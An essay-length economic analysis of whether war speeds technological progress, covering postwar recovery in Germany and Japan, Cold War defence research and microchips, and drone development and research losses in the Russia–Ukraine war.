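A simple production function shows how rebuilding raises growth:

output = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here A is technology, K is capital and L is labour, with the same weights as in Field's calculations. Suppose a war destroys half the capital but leaves technology and the workforce unchanged. Output falls to 0.5^0.3, or about 81 percent, of its earlier level.

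If the country rebuilds its capital over ten years, capital grows by 7.2 percent a year. This adds 0.3 × 7.2, or about 2 percentage points, to annual growth. An economy that normally grows by 2 percent a year would therefore grow by about 4 percent for a decade without inventing anything extra, and then return to 2 percent. A forecast that extended the 4 percent rate for another forty years would overestimate final output by a factor of more than two.

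TFP is accurate in this example because capital growth accounts for all the extra growth. It is less accurate when war disrupts production without destroying the machines, as happened in West Germany.

### West Germany's recovery

West German output grew by nearly 8 percent a year between 1950 and 1959. *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008) shows that rebuilding lost capital explains little of this. Wartime investment had been so high that West Germany's industrial capacity was 13 percent larger in 1948 than in 1936, even after the bombing. In the 1950s capital grew by about 6 percent a year. With a capital share of one third, this accounts for only 2 of the nearly 8 percentage points of annual growth.

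Germany's ability to use its factories collapsed after the Allies began concentrating their bombing on electricity, synthetic fuel and railways in mid-1944. Coal could no longer reach power stations and factories, and output fell by about two thirds in a year. Eichengreen and Ritschl estimate that total factor productivity fell by 69 percent between 1944 and 1946, far more than any loss of technical knowledge could explain.

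West Germany's total factor productivity grew by 15 to 20 percent a year from 1946 to 1950, as trains ran again and coal reached the factories. The country was mostly regaining efficiency it had lost. In 1950 productivity was still 30 to 40 percent below its 1941 level, which left room for several more years of rapid recovery.

Another possible explanation is that workers moved from small farms to more productive jobs in industry. The share of the workforce outside agriculture rose from 78 to 87 percent during the 1950s. Eichengreen and Ritschl calculate that this added at most 0.73 percentage points to annual growth, even on the extreme assumption that the workers who left had produced nothing on the farms.

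West Germany's output per person returned to roughly its 1900–1913 trend, and by the 1960s TFP growth had fallen to 2 percent a year or less, similar to Britain's. Extending a 13-year trend for half a century is a crude way to estimate where output would otherwise have been. Still, the slowdown is hard to reconcile with the war having permanently sped up technical progress, because growth should then have stayed high after output returned to the trend.

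Industry may have taken even longer to make a net gain in productivity. *The Wartime Origins of the Wirtschaftswunder* ("economic miracle", 2014) finds that the growth of West German industrial production from 1938 to 1955 was "entirely input-driven". Industry produced more because it used more labour and capital, but it used them no more efficiently than it had 17 years earlier. The backlog then allowed German industry to keep growing quickly for many more years.

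### Japan and its bombed cities

American bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities. *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that the cities' populations returned to their prewar trends in only about two decades. Even Hiroshima recovered. In *The economic dynamics of city structure*, Takeda and Yamagishi (2024) find that the pattern of where people lived and worked in the city returned within five years of the atomic bomb, because people and firms gain so much from being near one another.

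These results concern where people live, though they are often cited as proof that economies are resilient. Davis and Weinstein compared Japanese cities with one another, so a war that set back all of Japan equally would not show up in their results. A city can also regain its population while its factories use older methods than they would have used without the war.

Japan's output per person did not pass its wartime peak until the mid-1950s. The economy had then made up its losses, but it kept growing very quickly until the early 1970s. Much of this later growth was catch-up growth, which came from adopting foreign machinery and methods rather than from rebuilding. Neither rebuilding nor catch-up growth advanced the world's technological frontier. Dumke's *Reassessing the Wirtschaftswunder* found that reconstruction and the technology gap each contributed substantially to fast growth in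 16 rich countries between 1950 and 1980.

### Losses that grow for a decade

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) found much less recovery across a wider range of conflicts. *The Economic Consequences of War* examined 135 conflicts and 115 countries over the past 75 years, comparing each country that took part in a war with countries in the same region that stayed out of any conflict from five years before the war began until ten years after. Output in the countries at war was 3.3 percent lower at the start and 16 percent lower ten years later, with no sign of recovery.

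The worked example assumes that somebody pays for the rebuilding. Benmelech and Monteiro find that investment falls after a war and stays low, even though capital is scarce and should earn a high return. Their main explanation is a lack of credit. Firms borrow against their buildings and machines, so when a war destroys these, banks lend less and firms cannot afford to replace what they lost. Domestic credit fell by 8 percent at first and by 24 percent after ten years. If firms had simply wanted to borrow less, interest rates on loans would probably have fallen, but they did not.

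A shortage of credit explains the fall in investment better than the fall in output. Investment fell by 19 percent in poorer countries, where credit is harder to get, but by only 2.9 percent in richer ones. Output fell by similar amounts in both groups, so a shortage of credit cannot be the only reason it fell.

Ten years after the start of a civil war, output was 18 percent lower, compared with 10 percent for wars between states, which had little effect on investment. Countries that lost were 21 percent worse off, while those that won had no statistically significant loss.

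Federle and colleagues find a recovery after about 12 years, while Benmelech and Monteiro find losses still growing after ten. It is not clear why the results differ, but one possible reason is the choice of countries. The 60 economies in Federle and colleagues' data produce about 90 percent of world output, while Benmelech and Monteiro include many more poor countries. Federle and colleagues also compare a country with its own earlier trend, whereas Benmelech and Monteiro compare it with peaceful countries in its region, whose growth may have sped up in the meantime. The type of war is a less likely explanation, because civil wars make up most of both datasets and Federle and colleagues get similar results for civil wars alone.

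Benmelech and Monteiro also include countries that only sent troops abroad, so the larger loss is not an estimate for the countries where the fighting took place. Most of their cases are civil wars, and a conflict needs only 25 battle deaths a year to count. For a war between rich, industrialised powers, the figures from Federle and colleagues are probably the better starting point, though such a war could be far more destructive than the average they describe.

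### What made recovery possible

West Germany after 1945 had several advantages that many countries lack after a war. Most of its machines and a large skilled workforce had survived. Returning prisoners and refugees from the east raised its population by 9 percent between 1946 and 1950. Bombing had left too few homes in the industrial cities, so many of them first settled in farming areas, and it took years for them to reach the factories that needed workers.

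Skills alone were not enough for a boom, since Germany also had a skilled workforce after the First World War, when much less of the country had been damaged, and had no comparable boom. *West German Growth and Institutions, 1945-90* compares the two periods and stresses that after 1945 policymakers opened the country to international trade and stopped favouring cartels. It also credits the currency reform and the lifting of price controls with restoring market incentives. Eichengreen and Ritschl doubt that the break was so sharp, because the West German economy of the 1950s was still tightly regulated, often under rules from the 1930s. Both accounts could be partly right, since a country can open to trade while keeping strict rules at home.

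The division of Germany is a rough test of how much the postwar system mattered. The Allies had bombed cities in both halves of the country, but city populations in the West recovered as they had in Japan, while those in the East followed a different pattern. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union also removed more industrial equipment from its zone.

West Germany also had outside help. Ships carried coal across the Atlantic in 1946–47 to cover part of the shortfall from the Ruhr mines, and American aid under the Marshall Plan followed from 1948. Nobody can separate the effects of skills, trade and aid in a single country that had all three. Aid is the advantage most likely to be missing after a larger war, because it requires a rich country that has escaped serious damage, and a nuclear war might leave no such country.

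Peace also came quickly and completely to Germany and Japan. Both surrendered, and the occupying powers kept order. A civil war, by contrast, often leaves a government without control of its own territory, and owners who expect more fighting have little reason to rebuild.

### If every belligerent becomes a war site

Whether a war helps or harms a country's technology therefore depends heavily on where the fighting takes place. The most favourable evidence, including the long-run gains that Antolin-Diaz and Surico found after military build-ups, comes from the United States, whose mainland was out of danger. Distance might not protect a country in a future great-power war, because missiles can cross oceans and drones have struck targets far behind the front in Ukraine.

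A few hits do less damage than an invasion. Federle and colleagues count Israel as a war site because Iraq fired 42 Scud missiles at its cities in 1991, although the destruction was limited. The effect on technology would depend on what the weapons hit and how long the attacks lasted. In Germany, attacks on power, fuel and railways stopped factories that were largely intact, and accurate long-range weapons are well suited to attacks of this kind.

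If both sides could keep up attacks of this kind, neither would resemble the United States of 1941–45. Their governments could still spend heavily on weapons research, and a few military technologies might advance quickly. But the rest of each economy would probably behave like a war site's, with productivity falling during the war and years of catch-up growth afterward.

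## The Cold War: rivalry without great-power fighting

From the late 1940s until 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union prepared for a war with each other that never came. American and Chinese armies fought in Korea, where Soviet pilots also flew in secret, but none of the fighting came near American or Soviet factories. The Cold War is therefore a rough test of whether the fear of war can speed up technology without the destruction. Hoffman's tournament model would predict rapid progress in weapons, since both rivals survived and kept spending, but it makes no prediction about civilian technology.

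### Ruttan and Cowen

The economist Vernon Ruttan made the fullest case that civilian technology gained from military spending. In his 2006 book *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, he concluded that American military research and purchasing had been a major source of mass production, aircraft, space technology, computers, the internet and nuclear power, chiefly in their early years, when there were too few ordinary customers to pay for development.

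Ruttan's history of aircraft shows why government purchasing could matter as much as research. American factories made 14,020 aircraft in 1918 and only 328 in 1920, and he thought that orders from the army and the Post Office saved the industry from complete collapse. After the Second World War, Boeing built an experimental jet bomber for the air force and later based the 707 airliner on its design.

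The jet engine fits his argument less well. Nintil's *Is war necessary for economic growth?*, a review of the book, points out that Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both began work on jet engines with their own resources. The British air ministry considered Whittle's proposal too radical, and private investors helped to pay for his prototype. The American government's aeronautics committee dismissed jets in 1923 because they used too much fuel and were too costly to maintain, and wartime conservatism then kept it from adopting them. Armed forces did pay for most of the expensive later development.

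Ruttan doubted that the pattern would repeat. By the time he wrote, the American armed forces bought only a small share of most advanced technology, and he found it hard to imagine the government making such large, long commitments again without the threat of a major war.

The economist Tyler Cowen took up this worry in a 2014 *New York Times* column, *The Lack of Major Wars May Be Hurting Economic Growth*. Cowen argued that the possibility of war, more than war itself, makes governments take science and economic reform seriously, and that growth may have slowed partly because people in rich countries had come to expect peace. He did not recommend war, and said he would rather have peace with slower growth.

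The American response to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, supports Cowen's argument. Within a year the government had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, which later paid for the network that grew into the internet. The timing of the slowdown is harder to reconcile with his argument. Fieldhouse and Mertens show that American productivity growth fell markedly from the late 1960s, more than twenty years before the Cold War ended. Congress had cut research budgets after the moon landing and once the main nuclear forces were in place, even though fear of the Soviet Union persisted.

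### How military orders helped the microchip

Private firms made the main inventions behind modern electronics. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. In 1958 and 1959, Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to put several transistors and other parts on a single chip, called an integrated circuit. At the time, the army and the air force were funding other ways of shrinking electronics, which had little success.

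The early chips had almost no commercial market because they cost more than the separate parts they replaced. Designers of missiles and spacecraft were willing to pay more for low weight and reliability. In the early 1960s the air force chose integrated circuits for the guidance system of its Minuteman II missile, and NASA chose them for Apollo's guidance computer. These orders let manufacturers gain experience while chips were still too expensive for almost anyone else. Military buyers also wanted a second supplier for important parts, so firms had to share designs with competitors.

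John Tilton's 1971 study *International Diffusion of Technology* gives the industry's total sales, its average price and the share that went into defence and space equipment. The dollar split below is calculated from those figures.

| Year | Average price of an integrated circuit | Sales for defence and space ($ million) | Other sales ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 4 | 0 |
| 1964 | $18.50 | 35 | 6 |
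| 1966 | $5.05 | 78 | 70 |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 115 | 197 |

Output of integrated circuits rose from about 80,000 in 1962 to more than 130 million in 1968. The government was the only customer at first. Its purchases kept growing, but within about five years other customers were buying more. Commercial customers then pushed the technology in directions the armed forces had not asked for. Intel developed its first microprocessor, launched in 1971, for a Japanese maker of desktop calculators. By 1980 the Pentagon was running a programme to get faster chips into its weapons, because military electronics had fallen behind what civilians could buy.

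Nobody knows how long the chip would have taken to become cheap without those first orders. Computer makers had strong reasons to want it, so a delay of several years seems more likely than one of decades. Japan built a large semiconductor industry by selling mainly to makers of calculators and other consumer goods, but its firms were adopting American inventions, so their growth does not show who would have paid for the first expensive batches.

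The Soviet Union is a better guide to what military demand can do by itself. It faced the same rivalry and devoted a larger share of its output to it, but it had few commercial buyers for electronics and no firms competing to serve them. Soviet engineers had designed capable computers in the 1950s, but at the end of the 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's. Soviet productivity growth was close to zero by the 1980s. Rivalry had led the country to build advanced missiles and spacecraft, but it had not brought civilian industry to the technological frontier.

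### The first years of a build-up

Case histories cannot show whether the whole economy gained, because the engineers who designed missile guidance would otherwise have designed something else. Economists have tried to measure the total effect in several ways.

In *Costly Capital Reallocation and the Effects of Government Spending* (1998), Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro studied what happened soon after the start of the three large American military build-ups after 1945: those for the Korean War and the Vietnam War, and the one that began after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and continued under President Reagan. They dated each build-up from the political events that led people to expect higher spending, because the spending itself came later and could depend on the state of the economy. Manufacturing productivity and private consumption both fell after the build-ups.

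Their explanation is that machines and buildings are costly to move from one industry to another. Field describes a similar problem, on a much larger scale, in the retooling of 1942. The evidence covers only three episodes, and other shocks, such as the oil price rise of 1979–80, came at about the same time. Still, the result does not support the idea that technology in general speeds up as soon as a country starts to arm.

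### Private research and defence money

Moretti and colleagues examined whether defence research adds to private research or replaces it. A simple comparison would mislead if governments favour industries that are already growing, so the researchers predicted each industry's defence research funding using the national defence research budget and the industry's usual share of it. The national budget depends mostly on wars and politics. If it rises and private research then grows more in aerospace than in industries with little military work, the defence money is a likely cause.

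According to a summary published by the London School of Economics, 10 percent more defence research leads to about 4 percent more private research. In 2002 the American aerospace industry received about $3.0 billion for defence research, which led firms to spend an estimated $1.6 billion more of their own money. Private research also rose in the same industry abroad. German chemical firms, for example, did more research after American chemical firms received US defence money.

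The effect on productivity was tiny. American defence research grew by more than half between 2001 and 2004, after the 11 September attacks. They estimate that this increase added 0.006 percentage points to annual TFP growth, and less after accounting for the taxes or spending cuts that funded it. At that rate, it would take more than 160 years to raise productivity by an extra 1 percent. They also caution that defence research may not be the most efficient way to encourage private invention.

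### Defence and non-defence research over fifteen years

Fieldhouse and Mertens followed the whole American economy for longer. They collected the research budgets that Congress had approved for five large agencies since 1947 and found 257 significant changes, meaning real increases of at least 5 percent or cuts of at least 2.5 percent. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn the reason for each change, and set aside 46 that were responses to recessions, inflation or energy shocks. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as building nuclear submarines, closing a supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union or reducing deaths from cancer. In simplified form, they then estimated, separately for defence and other research:

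productivity h years later = γ × (change in research funding ÷ existing research capital) + controls

Research capital is the accumulated value of past research spending after allowing for obsolescence. γ measures the effect after h years, with a separate estimate for each quarter up to fifteen years ahead. The controls include earlier productivity, private research, share prices and news about military spending.

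After an increase in non-defence research funding that raised government research capital by 1 percent at its peak, TFP rose slowly, reaching a gain of about 0.2 percent after fifteen years. Other measures rose earlier, in a plausible order. The number of new doctorates in science and engineering was up by more than 1 percent after about ten years, and valuable patents also rose before TFP did.

Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate their return of 140 to 210 percent from a narrower estimate, which leaves out indirect gains from the new roads, schools and other infrastructure that followed. They find that 1 percent more non-defence research capital raises business output by about 0.06 percent. That capital has averaged 3.9 percent of national output, so in an economy with an output of $100, a 1 percent increase costs about 4 cents and adds roughly 6 cents of output every year, a return of about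 150 percent.

TFP was higher between two and eight years after an increase in defence research funding. By the end of the fifteen years, the estimated effect was negative, though mostly indistinguishable from zero. Fieldhouse and Mertens call their estimates of the return on defence research inconclusive. The temporary gain may not have come from research alone, because the funding increases usually came with large orders for military equipment.

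Cold War rivalry also drove some non-defence research funding. NASA, which was created in response to Sputnik, received more of the additional non-defence money than any other agency. When Fieldhouse and Mertens left NASA out, the estimated gain was about the same size, though less certain. Research therefore seems to have produced gains whether or not rivalry was the reason for funding it, although rivalry was the reason for some of the largest increases.

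### The research share of spending

Antolin-Diaz and Surico studied total military spending, of which research is only a small part. When military spending rose unexpectedly, national output at first rose by about a dollar for each extra dollar the government spent. Over fifteen years, the total gain was between $1.70 and $2 per extra dollar.

To find out why, Antolin-Diaz and Surico compared three kinds of spending surge of the same total size. Surges weighted towards everyday government consumption, such as salaries, had modest effects on output at most horizons. Those weighted towards equipment and buildings had larger effects, and those weighted towards research had the largest and longest-lasting effects. Military spending resembles all three at different times. The research share falls at the start of a build-up, when the government is buying weapons and constructing bases, and rises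 only later. *Defence spending fuels innovation*, London Business School's summary of the work, concludes that it is a mistake to infer from civilian spin-offs that wars push the frontier of knowledge.

Their research surges have a correlation of only 0.17 with surges in military spending. The Korean War, for example, brought a huge military build-up without a large rise in defence research, while the moon programme raised research without a war. This is good evidence that a country can get the benefit without fighting, but weaker evidence that it could do so without a rival, because by their own account the large American programmes were motivated partly by military competition, with Germany until 1945 and with the Soviet Union afterwards. The other motives included scientific progress and the priorities of different presidents.

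The historical record is also short for studying such slow effects. Even 125 years contain only about eight separate fifteen-year periods, and researchers cannot use the method to distinguish a permanent gain from one that fades after twenty years.

### Why the estimates disagree

The studies disagree much less when compared over the same period. Antolin-Diaz and Surico still found long-run gains after excluding either world war, the Korean War, or any two of the three. When they excluded all three, the long-run effects of military spending became small and statistically insignificant. Fieldhouse and Mertens use data that begin in 1948, after both world wars. Military build-ups on the scale of Vietnam or the Reagan years may be too small, or include too little research, to have a detectable effect on productivity.

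The results also depend on the period studied. Ramey and Shapiro picked up the early disruption. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that for each dollar added to defence research capital, private research capital was up to 85 cents higher after about five years than it would otherwise have been, and later up to 88 cents lower. A study that stopped after five years would support the conclusion of Moretti and his colleagues that defence money encourages private research, while one that looked only at the later years would show the opposite.

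Moretti and his colleagues compare industries and firms, so losses in other industries could offset part of the gain they measure, as with the wartime patent clusters. National data include such losses, but it is hard to separate the effect of defence research in them from everything else that affected the economy, which is one reason the national estimates are so imprecise.

Defence and non-defence spending also funded different kinds of research. Up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to development, such as turning a prototype into a working missile. Up to 32 cents of each extra non-defence dollar went to basic research, whose results more people can use, and funding for basic research stayed high after the rest had fallen. Much military work is also secret. If it is made public after twenty years, any benefit comes too late to appear in a study that follows the economy for fifteen.

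### How much military spending is too much

*The Economics of War* models military spending as helping growth up to a point and then harming it, which suggests a possible limit. With the model's main set of values, growth is highest when military spending is about 3 percent of output, and above about 6.5 percent the economy grows more slowly than it would with no military spending. With values meant to resemble the United States, these points rise to nearly 5 and nearly 10 percent.

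American military spending was around 9 percent of output for much of the 1950s and 1960s. In the model, that level is harmful under one set of values and slightly helpful under the other. The values are illustrative rather than estimated, so the model cannot settle which result is right. Its general shape is plausible, and the Soviet experience fits the harmful end, but a forecaster should not take a threshold from it.

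### Nuclear and biological weapons

The gains to civilian technology were slow and uncertain, but the rivalry clearly sped up weapons development. In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The first full-scale American test, in November 1952, released nearly 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of similar design three years later. The rocket that launched Sputnik was a missile Soviet engineers had designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

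*Great power conflict* reports that the world had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and more than 64,000 in 1986, an average growth rate of 16 percent a year. Most of this growth came from manufacturing known designs rather than inventing new ones. But the number of weapons matters as much as their novelty in estimating the danger of a later war.

The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after agreeing to a ban. The United States gave up its own offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons, but the treaty had no system of inspections. The Soviet programme continued for about two decades afterwards, and many of its scientists believed that the Americans were cheating too. In the worst known accidental release, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people.

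Soviet scientists also tried to use genetic engineering to make bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. American university researchers had developed the technique in 1973 for ordinary biology. As with fission in 1939, the discovery came from open civilian science, and military rivals then supplied the money and motive to turn it into a weapon.

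## The war in Ukraine since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the largest war in Europe since 1945. The war is the best present-day evidence on how technology changes in a large war, because both countries have put money, engineers and factories into it for nearly five years, and observers can often date a new weapon to within a few months. It is not a great-power war, however, because Ukraine is not a great power and the powers that arm it have stayed out of the fighting.

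Drones have changed the fastest. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target while watching its camera feed.

### From radio to cable to autonomy

Pilots controlled the first FPV drones by radio, which an enemy can jam by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. The pilot's side then switches frequencies, and the jammer has to find the new ones or spread its power over a wider band. Some Ukrainian radio links now detect jamming and change channels automatically, according to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*.

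According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the American research organisation CNA, estimated that both sides were developing new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thought a cycle typically took a few months but could take a few weeks.

Bigger changes took longer. In 2024 Russia introduced FPV drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable and receive commands through it, so there is no radio signal to jam. The Kyiv Independent credits them with a role in Russia's recapture of the part of the Kursk region that Ukraine had occupied. Defences against them include shotguns, physical barriers, radar tripwires and acoustic sensors, according to the Atlantic Council. A Ukrainian radio expert cited by the Institute for the Study of War said that adding a cable to Russia's Molniya drone would reduce its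 range and warhead size.

Fibre-optic drones took time to displace radio-controlled ones. In autumn 2025, a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv reported that the Russian forces facing it still relied mostly on radio control because they lacked trained operators. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that fibre-optic models made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about 20 percent.

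A drone that can find its own target doesn't need a radio or cable link. According to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russia began developing autonomous guidance in 2023 and used it in an attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026. Some Russian designs can select and strike a target without an operator.

| Change | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| A new drone or a new defence | Two weeks to three months |
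| Fibre-optic drones, from Russia's first use to 70% of the Ukrainian National Guard's drones | Two years |
| Autonomous guidance, from the start of Russian development to the December 2026 attack on Kyiv | Three to four years |

The short cycle that observers often quote therefore applies to adjustments to existing weapons. A new type of weapon still takes years to develop or become standard.

A similar contest is under way over Ukraine's cities. Russia began using Iranian Shahed attack drones in August 2022 and by 2023 had set up its own factories, which aimed to build 6,000 a year, according to Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025). Ukraine responded with cheap interceptor drones, and Russia then turned to faster, jet-powered models. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how both sides expanded this contest during 2026. By late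 September Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of the jet drones. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that, according to President Zelensky, captured Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

### Production figures

In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year. By 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, a 900-fold increase. In July 2026 Zelensky put production at 10 million drones of all kinds a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Long-range drones are a small part of this total, at about 300 a day in August 2026 (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026).

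These totals may be too high. The Australian Army Research Centre also reports that Ukrainian forces used a little over 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or about 2.4 million a year, roughly half the stated FPV production. Some of the difference could be drones held in stock, and some could come from factories reporting capacity instead of output. Production has still clearly grown. By October 2026, deliveries to the defence ministry were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

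Most of this growth came from making more copies of known designs, like the growth in nuclear warheads during the Cold War, so it shows how fast a country can mobilise its workshops rather than how fast it invents.

### Why adaptation is fast

Drone makers learn quickly whether a design works because the front is close and units tell them directly. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that armies need this direct contact between units and manufacturers for all their equipment, in peace as well as war. In the Second World War, American scientists had to travel to battle zones with their radar sets to get the same information.

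Ukraine also buys drones quickly. Since 2025, military units have been able to order them from a government online marketplace, partly with points they earn for confirmed hits. Charities buy drones too, and the Prytula Foundation, for example, has paid for interceptors that cost less than $2,000 each. A failure at that price matters little, so units can try a drone that would not pass peacetime tests, much as the American air force put the B-29 into service before it was ready.

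Attacks also serve as tests of the weapons used. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin believes that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet drones against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours partly to calibrate their guidance, and that it checked the results using videos posted by residents. He is inferring Russia's motives, but daylight attacks are otherwise hard to explain because the drones are more effective at night.

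Cheap civilian parts may matter most. Ukraine's jam-resistant radio links are adapted from software written for hobby drones. Russia's autonomous drones can run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer popular with hobbyists and schools, or on a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. The fibre-optic cable on Russian drones comes from China, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia found Ukraine’s drone weakness* (2025).

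The innovations are therefore mostly new combinations of existing components. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) points out that armies have used wire-guided weapons for decades, and telephone companies have long used optical fibre. Developers still had to find a way to unwind kilometres of fibre behind a fast-moving drone without breaking it. This is technical progress, but it fits Quiggin's argument that war mainly applies existing knowledge.

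Much of what each side learns also loses its value quickly. One Ukrainian officer says that light mid-range drones with warheads of up to 5 kilograms could disrupt supply lines earlier in the war but no longer can. American factories had a similar problem in 1945, when their experience building particular bombers became almost useless.

### If the countries making the parts were at war

Russia and Ukraine both depend on components from countries that are not fighting. Ukrainian intelligence found 93 foreign parts, 52 of them American, in the Geran-5, a small Russian cruise missile (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia’s new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology*). Sanctions have not stopped such parts from reaching Russia.

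A war between the United States and China would be different because the main suppliers would be fighting each other. American drone makers would lose Chinese motors, batteries and magnets, and Chinese ones would lose many foreign chips. Suppose a workshop's cycle for a new radio link takes six weeks, with four to design and test it and two to receive the parts. If the parts took six months to arrive from a new domestic factory, the cycle would lengthen to about seven months, however inventive the engineers were.

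The delay might be temporary. Great powers can build factories on a scale that Ukraine cannot, as the United States did when it created a synthetic rubber industry after losing its supply of natural rubber. They could also stockpile parts beforehand. But Ukraine has received foreign money as well as parts, including €1.2 billion from the European Union for drones and missiles in one week of October 2026. In a great-power war, the countries able to give such help might be fighting or under blockade themselves.

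Civilian companies in peaceful countries have also kept improving the cameras, chips and software that Russia and Ukraine use in their weapons. In Hoffman's model, weapons cannot keep improving for long without new knowledge, and these better parts have supplied it. A war that switched those companies to military production could slow the next round of improvements.

### Whether drones have transformed war

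Drones have changed the fighting near the front. In early 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment. The Atlantic Council reports that Sudanese militias, Mexican cartels and the Chinese army are acquiring fibre-optic drones, so the effects extend beyond Ukraine.

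The American political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the war was an evolution of earlier ones rather than a revolution. Tank losses were not unusually high by the standards of the Second World War, he wrote, and troops who spread out and dug in could still survive. Watling and Reynolds' finding that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets gives his view some support. Older weapons have kept improving too. According to Militarnyi (2026), Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming.

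Biddle wrote before Ukraine made FPV drones by the million, so his evidence on losses is out of date, but his broader point has held up better. Neither side has turned a lead in drones into a decisive victory, because the other has copied or countered each advance. Claims of sudden transformation also tend to be exaggerated. Euromaidan Press wrote in August 2025 that fibre-optic drones had made electronic warfare "obsolete overnight", but the Russians near Kharkiv were still flying mostly radio-controlled drones that autumn.

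Drones have probably transformed tactics but not yet what armies can achieve. For forecasters, this means that when both sides rapidly improve a weapon, military power need not change as much as the weapon does.

### Ukrainian science

The rest of Ukrainian research has shrunk. *The Effects of War on Ukrainian Research* (de Rassenfosse, Murovana and Uhlbach, 2023) reports an autumn 2022 survey of 2,559 people who were working as scientists in Ukraine when the invasion began. After weighting the answers to match the country's scientists by characteristics such as age and sex, it estimates that 18.5 percent had gone abroad and 17.6 percent had left academia or stopped doing research. Average time spent on research fell from 13 hours a week to about 10, a loss of roughly a fifth of the country's research capacity.

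The fall in hours was smaller than the fall in Ukraine's economic output, which dropped by 29.1 percent in 2022. But hours do not measure how much scientists could get done. Of those who stayed in Ukraine, 23.5 percent had lost access to important materials or equipment, and power cuts ruined complex experiments. The most productive scientists were also more likely to emigrate. Only 14 percent of the emigrants had an academic contract abroad lasting more than a year, so many may return or give up research.

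A later official count is much lower. *Implications of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for the international mobility* (Hladchenko, 2026) cites government figures from 2024, when 6.3 percent of scholars had gone abroad and 5.5 percent had moved within the country. Another 1,518 had joined the army, and 146 had been killed. Some emigrants had probably returned by then, and the two counts may define a scholar differently. The survey is better evidence on the first months of the war than on the permanent loss, which de Rassenfosse and colleagues put at about 7 percent of scientists.

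The effect varied by subject. *New Study Explores Publication Activity and Migration Trends of Ukrainian Scholars* (Rozhenok, 2026) reports that the most productive researchers in the social sciences and humanities mostly stayed, and many published more. Researchers in these fields rarely need laboratories. *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) finds that scholars who stayed published more on economic recovery, education and farming, and less on some areas of experimental physics.

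By 2024 the war had damaged or destroyed 1,443 buildings belonging to 177 scientific institutions, and UNESCO estimated that restoring them would cost more than $1.21 billion, PBS reports. In February 2026 a joint assessment by the World Bank, the Ukrainian government and others estimated the damage to education and science together at $13.9 billion, according to the Ministry of Education and Science of Ukraine's *$33.5 billion needed to restore Ukraine’s education and science sectors* (2026). On 28 September 2026 a Russian drone set fire to the head office of the National Academy of Sciences in Kyiv, as Hryn'ova (2026) describes in *There is nothing apolitical about the scientists behind Russian weapons*. Some institutes have also lost archives, databases and the results of many years' work, which are harder to replace than buildings.

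### Russian science

Russia has lost researchers too, although little of the fighting has taken place on its soil. Ding tracked scholars through the addresses on their papers and found that more than 5,500 left Russia in 2023, compared with more than 1,600 who left Ukraine. Between 2021 and 2023, the number publishing at home fell by over 60,000 in Russia and by 13,000 in Ukraine. Russia has about four times as many scholars in the data, so both countries lost a similar share of their publishing scholars.

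The war probably did not harm research equally in both countries, and part of the decline may come from the method. Ding followed only scholars who had published before 2014, so ordinary retirements reduce the numbers every year, and databases may have been missing some papers from 2023. The sharp drop after 2021 still suggests that the war had an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

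Scholars who stayed in Russia published less in nuclear physics, plasma physics and parts of materials science. Ding blames the loss of foreign partners and sanctions, which restrict access to equipment, chemicals and software. These trends cover the whole period since 2014, so they do not show how much of the decline began with the 2022 invasion.

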